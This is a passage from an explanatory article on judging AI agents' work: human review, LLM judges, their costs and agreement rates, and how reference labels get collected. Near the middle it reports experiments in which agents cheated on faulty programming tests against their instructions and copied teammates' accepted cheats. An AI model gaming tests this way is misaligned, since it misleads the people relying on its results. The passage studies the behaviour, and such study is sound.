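# Judging the Work of AI Agents: Human Evaluators, LLM Judges and Human Spot-Checks

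## Agents, their products and the two kinds of evaluator

Evaluating an AI agent means deciding whether something it has produced, such as a report, a code change or a completed booking, is good enough to use. An agentic system consists of one or more language models that plan, use tools such as web search, and act over many steps to finish a task. If several models divide the work, it is a multi-agent system. Two kinds of evaluator do most of the judging: people and other language models instructed to grade. Models are faster and cost less than people, but they make mistakes of their own, so anyone who relies on them has to find out how far to trust them.

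Suppose a company wants a report on the market for electric-car fast chargers. A planner agent splits the request into questions about market size, competitors and regulation. A researcher agent searches the web and company filings and passes back figures with their sources. A writer agent uses the figures to write a ten-page report. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real system much like this, in which a lead agent plans, subagents search in parallel, and a citation agent matches the finished claims to sources. *AutoMARS* (Quan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar team for supply-chain risk, with a manager agent, one agent per type of risk, and a "reflection" agent that sends the assessment back until it finds no more gaps.

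### The deliverable and the trajectory

The deliverable is the end product, which may be a document, a code change, or a changed state such as a cancelled booking. The trajectory is the full record of the agents' messages, tool calls and observations that led to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

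Evaluators disagree about how much weight each deserves. The argument for judging the deliverable is that agents can do good work in different ways. One agent may consult three sources and another ten, and both may reach the right answer, so a grader that requires particular steps will fail sound work. For agents that change records or files, Anthropic had success judging the end state rather than each turn, and suggests adding checkpoints in long workflows.

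In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue, by contrast, that developers can learn little from a final result alone about where a system went wrong. They gave three coding systems 55 software tasks with a total of 365 requirements. They counted a requirement as met only if the ones it depended on were also met. Two of the systems met about 29% of the requirements and the third met under 7%. But the two better systems each completed only one whole task and the third completed none, so the three look almost equally bad when judged on whole tasks alone.

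The trajectory also matters because outputs that receive the same final verdict can be produced in very different ways. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that agents may adopt, revise or reject each other's errors and still arrive at the same right or wrong answer. A market report that is correct because the writer happened to drop a false figure gives less reason to trust next month's report than one in which the figure was never false.

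End-state checks can also reject a good solution because it differs from the expected one. In a simulated airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the test marked it as a failure. For the market report, it makes sense to judge the document first, then open the trajectory if the document fails or contains a claim that nobody can check from the page.

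### Why a team's product is hard to judge

Several agents produced the report, so a wrong market-size figure could have come from any of them. The planner may have asked for the wrong year, the researcher may have misread a table, or the writer may have mixed up two currencies. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy sorts 1,642 trajectories from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Checking each agent separately can miss failures that arise only from the way the parts interact.

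Errors can also spread before they become visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covers 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. Later agents may not catch the mistake. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that a wrong message pulls the next agent towards that particular wrong answer, even though the agent has enough evidence to correct it.

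*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces errors through a chain of four agents (researcher, analyst, writer, reviewer) working on company filings. One example starts with a false cost figure for Boeing, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from it. The writer then attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, which makes the error look like analysis. The reviewer, which has no access to the filings, approves the text as sound.

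They planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's output and asked a GPT-4o judge, also without the filings, to flag suspicious claims at each stage:

| Text under review | Planted errors the judge flagged |
|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% |

Part of this fall may have occurred because some of the errors the judge "missed" had dropped out before the final text. In a companion run with a different model and no checking, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still present in the final text. The planted errors were also all numerical, and the agents ran on models that are now old. Still, evaluators can check a raw figure next to its source more easily than a paragraph later built on it, and the trajectory contains the raw figure.

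Market reports also have an answer key for only some of their parts. A company's third-quarter revenue is public record, so a program check (a fixed, coded test that calls no model) can compare the numbers. But two good analysts would structure a report on fast chargers differently and emphasize different things, and both reports could be acceptable. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether research is comprehensive, that a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards, and that the underlying facts keep changing. An evaluator using a reference report from last spring could mark down a correct report written today.

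An agent that produces one good report may not produce another, because agents behave differently from run to run. A system that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

### People and LLM judges

The human evaluator may be a developer trying out the system, a crowd worker choosing between two answers, or a specialist who knows the charging industry. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) rates specialist review as the highest-quality form of human evaluation, but too slow and costly to run continuously. Teams mostly use specialists to calibrate a cheaper evaluation method.

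An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another system's work or mark it pass or fail. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) usefully counts each combination of model and prompt as one judge, so changing the prompt creates a different judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is everything else the judge receives (criteria, reference answers, source texts) and ŷ is the verdict. If the decisive evidence is in neither x nor C, the judge must reach its verdict without it. An agentic judge can gather that evidence by opening files, running code or inspecting the trajectory.

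Human evaluators and LLM judges detect different things. At Anthropic, an LLM judge graded hundreds of outputs from a research system for accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. Human testers noticed that early versions of the system tended to choose content farms (pages built to rank high in search results) over academic papers and other authoritative sources.

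Early automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE measured how far a text's wording overlapped with a reference text, and they tracked human judgment poorly on creative or varied writing. In 2023, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues) used GPT-4 to score texts without a reference. The same year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with those of 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time on the opening questions, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. In 2024, Zhuge and colleagues introduced a judge that could inspect a software project directly. It matched the consensus of three experts on about 90% of requirements, compared with 70% for an ordinary LLM judge. These figures describe models several generations old, and the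 2023 ones concern chat answers rather than the work of agents. By 2026, LLM judges had become routine. They rank models, supply the reward signal in training and filter synthetic data, as You and colleagues report, and companies such as Microsoft build custom graders into the products customers use to make their own agents.

### Three forms of verdict

In a pairwise choice, the evaluator sees two reports on the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits work with no answer key, since comparing is often easier than grading. However, the number of pairs grows quickly (six reports make 15 pairs, twenty make 190), and the evaluator may pick a bad report because the other is worse.

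Numeric scoring rates each report on its own, for instance from 1 to 10, and scales well. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Anthropic's research team tried using several judges, one for each aspect of quality, but found that a single call returning a score from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass/fail grade was more consistent and closer to human judgment.

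A pass/fail rubric divides quality into separate criteria, each marked yes or no. A developer guide from Anthropic gives an example similar to the market report, in which one agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging. A separate grader opens every cited page, looks for the quoted words, checks that they support the claim, and scores coverage against a seven-item checklist. The grader finds a citation to a press release where the rubric requires a 10-K, the annual report that US companies file with their regulator.

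A judge prompt for one such criterion can be very short:

> Below are a market report and the text of the sources it cites. Check only whether every market-size figure in the report matches its cited source. First explain your finding in one or two sentences. Then answer "pass" or "fail". Return JSON with the fields "explanation" and "answer".

With invented figures, the reply might be:

```json
{
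  "explanation": "The report gives 2025 sales of $7.1 billion. The cited filing gives $6.3 billion.",
  "answer": "fail"
}
```

Biskupski and Kleber used this two-field format because a program can read the verdict directly. The explanation helps a person follow up, but it may not give the real reason for the verdict.

### What "gold standard" claims

Papers on LLM judges regularly call human evaluation the "gold standard". The usage goes back at least to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues applied it specifically to measuring human preferences. In that case the claim is close to true by definition, because the answer people prefer is the one they choose. *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback* (2023) used the phrase in a similar sense, for alignment with human values.

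Later writers make stronger claims for human judgment. Biskupski and Kleber call human experts the gold standard for *accurate* assessment, and Anthropic lists "gold standard quality" among the strengths of human graders generally. But whether a sales figure matches a filing doesn't depend on preference, and a tired reviewer can get it wrong. In Biskupski and Kleber's study, the ground truth came from a single annotator. In Zhuge and colleagues' study, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their verdicts. The more modest term "reference standard", used by You and colleagues, fits better. A human verdict can be fallible and still serve as the reference label, the verdict against which a judge is measured.

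### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same work again later, and valid if its verdict measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that the terms come from measurement theory in the social sciences, where these properties are called test-retest reliability and construct validity. A judge that always prefers the longest report may be perfectly reliable without being valid.

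A judge's reliability is easier to test than its agreement with people, because the test needs no human labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends testing reliability first, and comparing the judge with people only once it gives consistent results across variations of the prompt. That order makes sense, but consistency is very weak evidence that a judge will agree with people.

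Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured the gap. Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers made two kinds of edit to the claims. Harmless edits changed only the style, and the verdict should have stayed put. Meaningful edits changed how much was being claimed, as when "sales may rise in Norway" becomes "sales will rise across Europe", and the verdict should have moved. Human annotators decided which edits were meaningful. This gives two numbers for each judge:

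- S, the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stayed the same
- R, the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changed.

A judge needs to keep its verdict when an edit doesn't matter (S) and change it when an edit does (R). A judge that passes everything scores S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, though each averages 0.5. Across seven judges, with cut-offs set so that S was at least 0.90, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges usually held steady when they should have, but they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. The study covers only overclaiming, so the result may not hold for other qualities, but overclaiming is common in market reports.

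In multi-agent work, an LLM judge can count an agent's report of a teammate's error as a hallucination. Rodrigues (2026) found this problem in his own research, described in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. Three agents planned a trip, and one had the wrong destination in its instructions. When every agent could read the others' output, the hallucination rate measured by an LLM judge rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The false destination seemed to be spreading through the team, but the judge had been told to flag any statement that contradicted the facts. When an agent caught the error and wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task specified Barcelona, the judge marked it down for mentioning Lisbon.

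Rodrigues then had three LLM judges from different vendors separate what each output asserted from what it only reported. When he counted only assertions, the increase disappeared (−0.021, 95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). When he counted mentions, the same judges largely reproduced the original effect. The first judge's labels had therefore been a fairly reliable measure of mentions, but the study was about assertions. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that errors had spread. The new labels also come from LLM judges, and the human check on them is still pending.

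## What human and machine verdicts cost

An expert may need almost two hours to judge one piece of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *GDPval* (2025), which tested whether AI models could do the work of 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and real estate brokers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The cost figures cover the 220 tasks that OpenAI released.

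To grade a model, OpenAI gave other experts from the same occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and asked them to rank the deliverables. The experts could sometimes guess which was which. OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. Doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361, about four times as much. OpenAI calculated these costs from the median wage in each occupation, which probably understates what such experienced people charge. Some specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of labelling by an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour, and at that rate a 109-minute review would cost about $900.

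OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 each, those would cost about $170,000. The actual cost was probably lower, because the 109 minutes is how long an expert took on first seeing a task, and later comparisons on the same task should go faster.

### How well a cheaper grader matched the experts

OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. To measure its agreement with the experts, the researchers turned each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if it preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's number and A is the automated grader's, their agreement on one comparison is

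agreement = 1 − |H − A|

A pair of verdicts scores 1 if they match, 0.5 if only one is a tie, and 0 if they pick opposite winners. By this measure, agreement averaged 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between the grader and an expert.

The gap of five percentage points understates the difference between the experts and the grader because the measure does not correct for chance. Calling every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The experts score about 21 points above 50% and the grader about 16, so the grader's margin is roughly three quarters of the experts'.

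These averages also exclude the 12 of 220 tasks that OpenAI marked as ungradable. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python, may display some fonts incorrectly and has trouble with sounds other than speech. It also agreed less with experts on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, which may be a sign of self-preference (a judge's tendency to rate its own model family's work too highly). OpenAI still recommends expert comparison and does not consider the grader a full substitute for it.

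### Paying for review and for failed work

GPT-5 produced a deliverable for about $0.76, 474 times less than the professional's $361. But someone still has to check the deliverable, and redo the task if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues call this "try 1 time, then fix it", and give its expected cost as

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of the expert's review, H is now the cost of doing the task by hand, and w is the share of deliverables that experts rated better than the professional's. For GPT-5, w was 39.0%, so the expert redoes the other 61%:

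$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

That is only 1.18 times cheaper than having the professional do the task from the start. The other models did worse:

| Model | Deliverables rated better than the professional's | Times cheaper before review | Times cheaper after review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
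| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, but using it raised the total cost. With these averages, a model has to win about 24% of the time for the savings to cover the cost of reviewing its work ($86.76 per review ÷ $361 saved per win).

All four models are now old, and newer ones presumably win more often. As the win rate w rises, less work needs redoing and review makes up a larger share of the total cost. At a win rate of 80%, the total would be $159, more than half of it for review. If expert review still cost $86 per deliverable, even a model that always won and cost nothing to run would be only about 4.2 times cheaper than the professional. Reducing that review cost is the main economic reason to use an LLM judge.

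The formula probably understates the savings from using the models. It assumes the expert redoes every deliverable that ties with or loses to the professional's, though many of these would be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, GPT-5 would be about 2.4 times cheaper than the professional. The formula also leaves out the cost of reviewing human work, which many employers pay anyway.

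Other estimates leave out the cost of review. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) reran the 220 tasks with newer models and a cheap LLM judge. They counted a task's full value if the AI's deliverable won or tied and nothing if it lost, then subtracted the cost of running the AI. The best of their five models, GLM 5.2, had a net value of $72.27 per task. An $86 expert review would cost more than that, although the two averages weight the tasks differently. Their judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%.

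### What a judge charges for a verdict

The price of a judge call depends mostly on how much the judge reads. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) prices a short call (about 600 tokens in and 30 out) at $0.000195 for a cheap judge and $0.00156 for a strong one. At the higher price, the $86 spent on one expert review would buy about 55,000 verdicts.

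But 600 tokens is less than about a page of text. Suppose a judge has to compare a ten-page market report of 7,000 tokens with 40,000 tokens of source text and write a 500-token reply. The list price of GPT-5.6 Terra in 2026 is $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, so the verdict would cost about ten cents.

Judging a trajectory usually takes more reading. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their trajectories average 55 steps, each with a screenshot. Labelling every step took a human annotator 5 to 20 hours per task, and the 305 tasks took more than 5,000 hours in total. An LLM judge read each whole trajectory in a single call.

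*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) gives costs for shopping agents, which a judge scored on several criteria. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agentic judges graded agents' conversions of neuroscience datasets.

| Work under review | Tokens the judge used | Price or time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | about 630 | $0.0002 to $0.0016 | Li |
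| Shopping task | about 90,000 | $0.59, including a simulated customer | *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* |
| Computer-use trajectory | about 145,000 read, plus the reply | $0.03 to $0.82 | Wang and colleagues |
| Dataset conversion, agentic judge | about 640,000 to 1.2 million | about 3 to 6 minutes | *Neurodata Without Boredom* |

Judging often costs much less than running the agents. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, the judges and simulated users together cost $17 to $26 per model tested, while running the agents cost about $590 per model on average.

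More expensive judges are usually more accurate, but the gains shrink as the price rises. The cheapest judge that Wang and colleagues tried cost $9.53 for all 305 tasks and judged 84.3% of subgoals, the intermediate steps of a task, correctly. The same small model, set to reason for as long as possible, cost $15.45 and judged 91.2% correctly. The most expensive judge cost $249.60 and reached 94.1%, compared with 95.6% for a human reviewer working independently.

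The cost of an agentic judge is harder to predict, because what the judge finds determines what it opens next. Costs and delays compound when later checks depend on earlier ones, as You and colleagues note. On 43 computer-use cases, *SeekJudge* (2026) found that an agentic judge built on OpenAI's Codex cost about a hundred times as much as a small judge trained for the job.

An agentic judge can also cost about the same as an ordinary one. Zhuge and colleagues reported these costs for judging the three coding systems on their software benchmark, DevAI:

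| Evaluator | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three human experts | 86.5 hours of work | $1,297.50 |
| Agentic judge | 118 minutes | $30.58 |
| Ordinary LLM judge | 11 minutes | $29.63 |

The agentic judge picked out the files it needed, while the ordinary judge read a lot of irrelevant material. The agentic judge therefore cost only slightly more despite its extra steps, but it took about eleven times as long.

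The human cost in this comparison depends on the wage and on whether one expert's opinion is enough. The researchers assumed that experts with more than five years in AI would earn $15 an hour, which an earlier version of the paper called a "minimum wage". At about $47 an hour, the rate implied by GDPval's reviews, the human evaluation would cost about $4,100. The 86.5 hours cover three people who each judged the work (58 hours in total) and then debated until they agreed (28.5 hours). One expert working alone would have needed about 19 hours, or $290 at the lower wage. The agentic judge was therefore roughly 10 to 130 times cheaper.

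### Costs before and after the call

Someone has to decide what the judge should look for, and language models can help. Wang and colleagues had a model split each task into subgoals, and people then checked and corrected the lists. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions. Extraction takes about five model calls and 35,000 tokens, and the team can reuse the rules for every trajectory produced under the same instructions. Checking each trajectory takes about nine more calls. But AgentPex needs written instructions, and few companies have written down what makes a good market report.

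Tuning the judge takes expert time too. Wang and colleagues first planned to ask about every step and every subgoal separately, which would have taken around 500 calls for an average trajectory. They then tried one call per step, and finally a single call for everything, making tens of smaller changes to the prompt along the way. Requests with hundreds of screenshots were so large that only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them.

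A team also needs human verdicts to find out whether the judge is any good. If F is the total set-up cost, c is the price of a call and n is the number of verdicts the team gets before it has to repeat the set-up, then

cost per verdict = c + F ÷ n

Suppose the company with the market reports pays experts $86 per report to review 200 of them, for a total of $17,200. If an LLM judge then scores 5,000 reports at ten cents each, each verdict costs about $3.54 with the human reviews included. If the company has to start again after 500 reports, each verdict costs $34.50. An LLM judge is poor value for a small batch of work. The number of human reviews to buy depends on how closely the judge agrees with people.

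The company has to test the judge again whenever its model changes, and the provider may change the model without announcing it. Li points out that a silent update can lower scores even when the product hasn't changed. Repeating the test can cost about $20 instead of another $17,200, because the new judge can score the same 200 reports and the company can reuse the human verdicts on them. It needs new human verdicts mainly when the reports change, for example when the agents start covering a new industry.

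### What a false pass costs

A judge can reject work that people would pass (a false fail) or accept work that they would fail (a false pass). According to *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of judges on long computer tasks, false fails make an agent look worse than it is and lead developers to discard good training examples, while false passes make it look better than it is and lead them to keep bad ones.

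For a company using the work, a false pass can be much more expensive than a false fail. A false fail wastes at most the cost of redoing the task, which averaged $361 in GDPval. A false pass may send a client the wrong figures. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses in GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. These were less than 2% of all its deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of such mistakes out of their formula.

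Whether human review is worth paying for could easily depend on how much a missed mistake costs. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of all reports, and expert review at $86 per report catches every one of those mistakes, the review saves money once the average mistake costs more than $4,300 ($86 ÷ 0.02).

In a team of agents, one false pass can also lead to others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents copy a teammate's cheating. Most of the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

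An automated check, with no LLM judge involved, marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it wrongly accepted the cheats. Agents could then see their teammates' code and whether the check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from the verdict and part from seeing the code. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an LLM judge reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

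The timing of a correction also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 82% of agents cheated if the check had already accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 20% if the earlier cheat had no verdict. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation: 70% did, compared with 32% of agents that had started without examples. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

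These results may not carry over to every team. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems, so nobody knows whether a writer agent would copy an invented market share from a report that had passed review. Still, a team that shares its accepted work should include possible copies when it estimates the harm from a false pass. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agents can't see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but he has not tested that.

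## Collecting human verdicts that can serve as the reference

The company with the market reports is about to spend $17,200 on human reviews, and every later measurement of its judge will depend on them. If a reviewer overlooks a false sales figure and the judge catches it, the company will count the judge's correct verdict as a mistake. A good labelling procedure reduces the reviewers' errors and records where they disagreed.

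### The labelling procedure

The company should begin by finding reviewers who know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six researchers who study web agents (agents that operate a browser) judge whether such agents had finished their tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review code written by agents for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts. The market reports need an analyst who knows the charging industry, because a generalist may not notice that a major competitor is missing.

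The reviewers then need written criteria for awkward cases, such as whether an agent has succeeded if it books a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, assumed that most users care more about the table than the website. Their guidelines also allowed an agent to round $5.95 to $6, but not to buy a warranty that nobody had requested.

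It helps to ask reviewers about the outcome and the process separately. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall may have worked well, but the user still has nothing. A single pass/fail question forces the reviewer to ignore one of those facts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) asked three questions about customer-service agents: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the company's policy, and whether it was right to change the customer's record or leave it alone.

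Reviewers should first practise on items with known answers. Rosset and colleagues gave their contractors 10 practice trajectories. The company could plant a wrong figure in a few reports, as Singh and Pawar did, so that nobody can dispute what the reviewer should have found.

Reviewers should not see which system produced the work or what any machine evaluator decided about it. Im showed annotators the policy, the conversation, and every action that changed the database, but withheld the model's name, the verdicts of all the automatic evaluators, and the benchmark's answer key. Machine verdicts strongly influence annotators. In Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators' agreement with a judge rose from 79% to 91% after they saw its verdicts and reasons. Some of that rise came from real mistakes that the judge had pointed out, but labels collected this way no longer independently test the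 judge. METR did not tell maintainers whether a person or an agent had written the code, but did tell them that it had passed automatic tests. If that influenced them, it probably made them more lenient.

At least two people should label each item, and they should not discuss it until all have finished. For the company's 200 reports, using two reviewers doubles the cost to $34,400 and takes about 730 hours at GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review. Labelling only a random part of the sample twice is cheaper and still measures how often reviewers disagree, but it doesn't correct labelling mistakes in the other reports.

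The next step is to measure agreement. The share of matching verdicts can look impressive when most of the work is good, because two people who pass nearly everything will usually match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which the reviewers gave the same verdict, and pₑ is the share on which chance alone would make them match, given how often each of them passes work. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. Rosset and colleagues' annotators matched on 79.6% of their verdicts about the outcome. The chance level implied by their figures is about 52.6%, so

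κ = (0.796 − 0.526) ÷ (1 − 0.526) ≈ 0.57

Finally, someone has to settle disagreements between annotators. Rosset and colleagues had a third annotator break ties, which is quick but gives no reason for the result. Im's two annotators disagreed on at least one point in 62 of 120 conversations. They met, reviewed the evidence again and wrote a justification for each final label. Im also published the original labels, so anyone can check whether the conclusions depend on how the disagreements were settled. This check is useful because the more senior or stubborn person can win a discussion, and Im himself was one of the two annotators.

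### What experts agree on

Reviewers agree most when they are asked only whether the agent did what the user asked, and less when they have to judge how well it worked or whether a piece of research is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers separately. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

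| Work under review | Question | Same verdict | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | Did the agent achieve the goal? | 89.3% | about 0.78 (estimate) | Lù and colleagues |
| Web tasks | Would a reasonable user consider the task done? | 79.6% | 0.57 | Rosset and colleagues |
| Web tasks | Did the agent work well? | 72.8% | 0.45 | Rosset and colleagues |
| Research papers | Accept or reject? | about 75% | not given | NeurIPS experiments, in Kirgis and colleagues |

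The estimate of 0.78 assumes that both annotators passed about 42% of the trajectories, the success rate that Lù and colleagues report for that agent and set of tasks. Their annotators were researchers in the same field, while Rosset and colleagues used contractors for these labels. This difference may explain part of the gap between the first two rows.

Reading the same rules doesn't guarantee agreement either. In Im's study, kappa was 0.686 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly but only 0.306 on whether it had followed the policy, even after the annotators had clarified that criterion. Annotators can check a database to see whether a reservation exists, but they have to judge for themselves whether an agent that gave up after one failed search made a reasonable effort, and two careful people can expect different amounts of effort.

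### Criteria shift as reviewers read

Reviewers often change their standards while they work. Shankar and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe this problem clearly, in *Who Validates the Validators?*, and called it "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of their criteria only by grading.

This happens because nobody can list every way a piece of work might go wrong. Suppose the company requires a source for every market-size figure. The first nine reports seem fine. The tenth cites five websites, and the reviewer notices that all five copied the same press release. The reviewer now wants independent sources, but has already passed nine reports without checking for them. Unless someone rechecks those nine, the sample will contain labels from two standards, and a judge that applies the new rule consistently will seem wrong about the old reports.

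One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators described a similar change. The task was to list a set of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps. The agent had found the right page and extracted the names, so the annotator first thought it had nearly succeeded. But the final answer left out the list. After that, the annotator began to distinguish between finding information and giving it to the user.

A team can't prevent such discoveries, but it can try to make them early. It could label 20 or 30 reports as a pilot, revise the criteria, and then relabel the pilot reports under the final version. It should record with each label the version number of the criteria used. If the criteria change later, someone has to recheck the earlier reports on the point that changed.

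Teams also need a limit on revisions, or they may keep adjusting the criteria until the agreement figures look good. Im decided in advance to allow one meeting about the policy criterion, followed by one independent re-labelling. The annotators decided that a conversation complied with the policy if the final state of the database did, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake on the way. This made the question clearer but narrower, because corrected violations no longer count.

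Standards can also change over longer periods. METR points out that maintainers may change what they expect of code as agents write and review more of it. A label from last year may then be out of date even if the reviewer made no mistake.

### AgentRewardBench and its re-check

AgentRewardBench was an early large test of LLM judges on web agents. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models, doing tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and updating business records. For each trajectory, an expert reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, then judged whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had done anything unnecessary with possible side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop.

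They then compared 12 LLM judges' verdicts on success with the experts' verdicts. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%. Precision is the share of the work a judge passed that the experts also passed, so at least 30% of each judge's passes were false passes. These judges are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

The 89.3% agreement between annotators that is often quoted with these results covers only the question about success. It is based on about 100 of the 1,302 trajectories, because the second annotator labelled only one agent's trajectories on one of the five benchmarks.

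Rosset and colleagues later had an expert re-check 30 trajectories, chosen at random from those that the original annotators had labelled successful and in which the agent had stopped by itself. The expert rejected 8 (27%). In one, the user had asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had opened a mattress listing whose picture was a phone screenshot.

That share is surprisingly high for expert labels, but with only 30 trajectories, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The single expert who reviewed them followed Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, so some of the rejections may reflect stricter rules rather than mistakes in the original labels. The expert also reviewed only trajectories labelled as successes, so nobody knows how many of the labelled failures were really successes.

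Even so, the re-check makes it hard to treat these "gold standard" labels as correct answers. The 89.3% shows that the annotators were fairly consistent, but annotators who share a blind spot can agree almost perfectly. A judge that noticed the phone screenshot would have had its correct verdict counted as a false fail. Anyone who uses such labels as a reference should say who wrote them, under which rules, and what happened when somebody checked them.

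Automated checks can be a worse reference than human labels. On AgentRewardBench, the benchmarks' own program checks passed only 55.9% of the trajectories that experts had passed. One check rejected a correct answer about Acadia National Park because the agent had put the name in a full sentence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared an agentic judge with test scripts and with human evaluators on the same computer tasks. The judge agreed with the scripts 83.1% of the time and with the humans 92.9% of the time, so much of its apparent error was error in the scripts.

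### When experts reject what machines accepted

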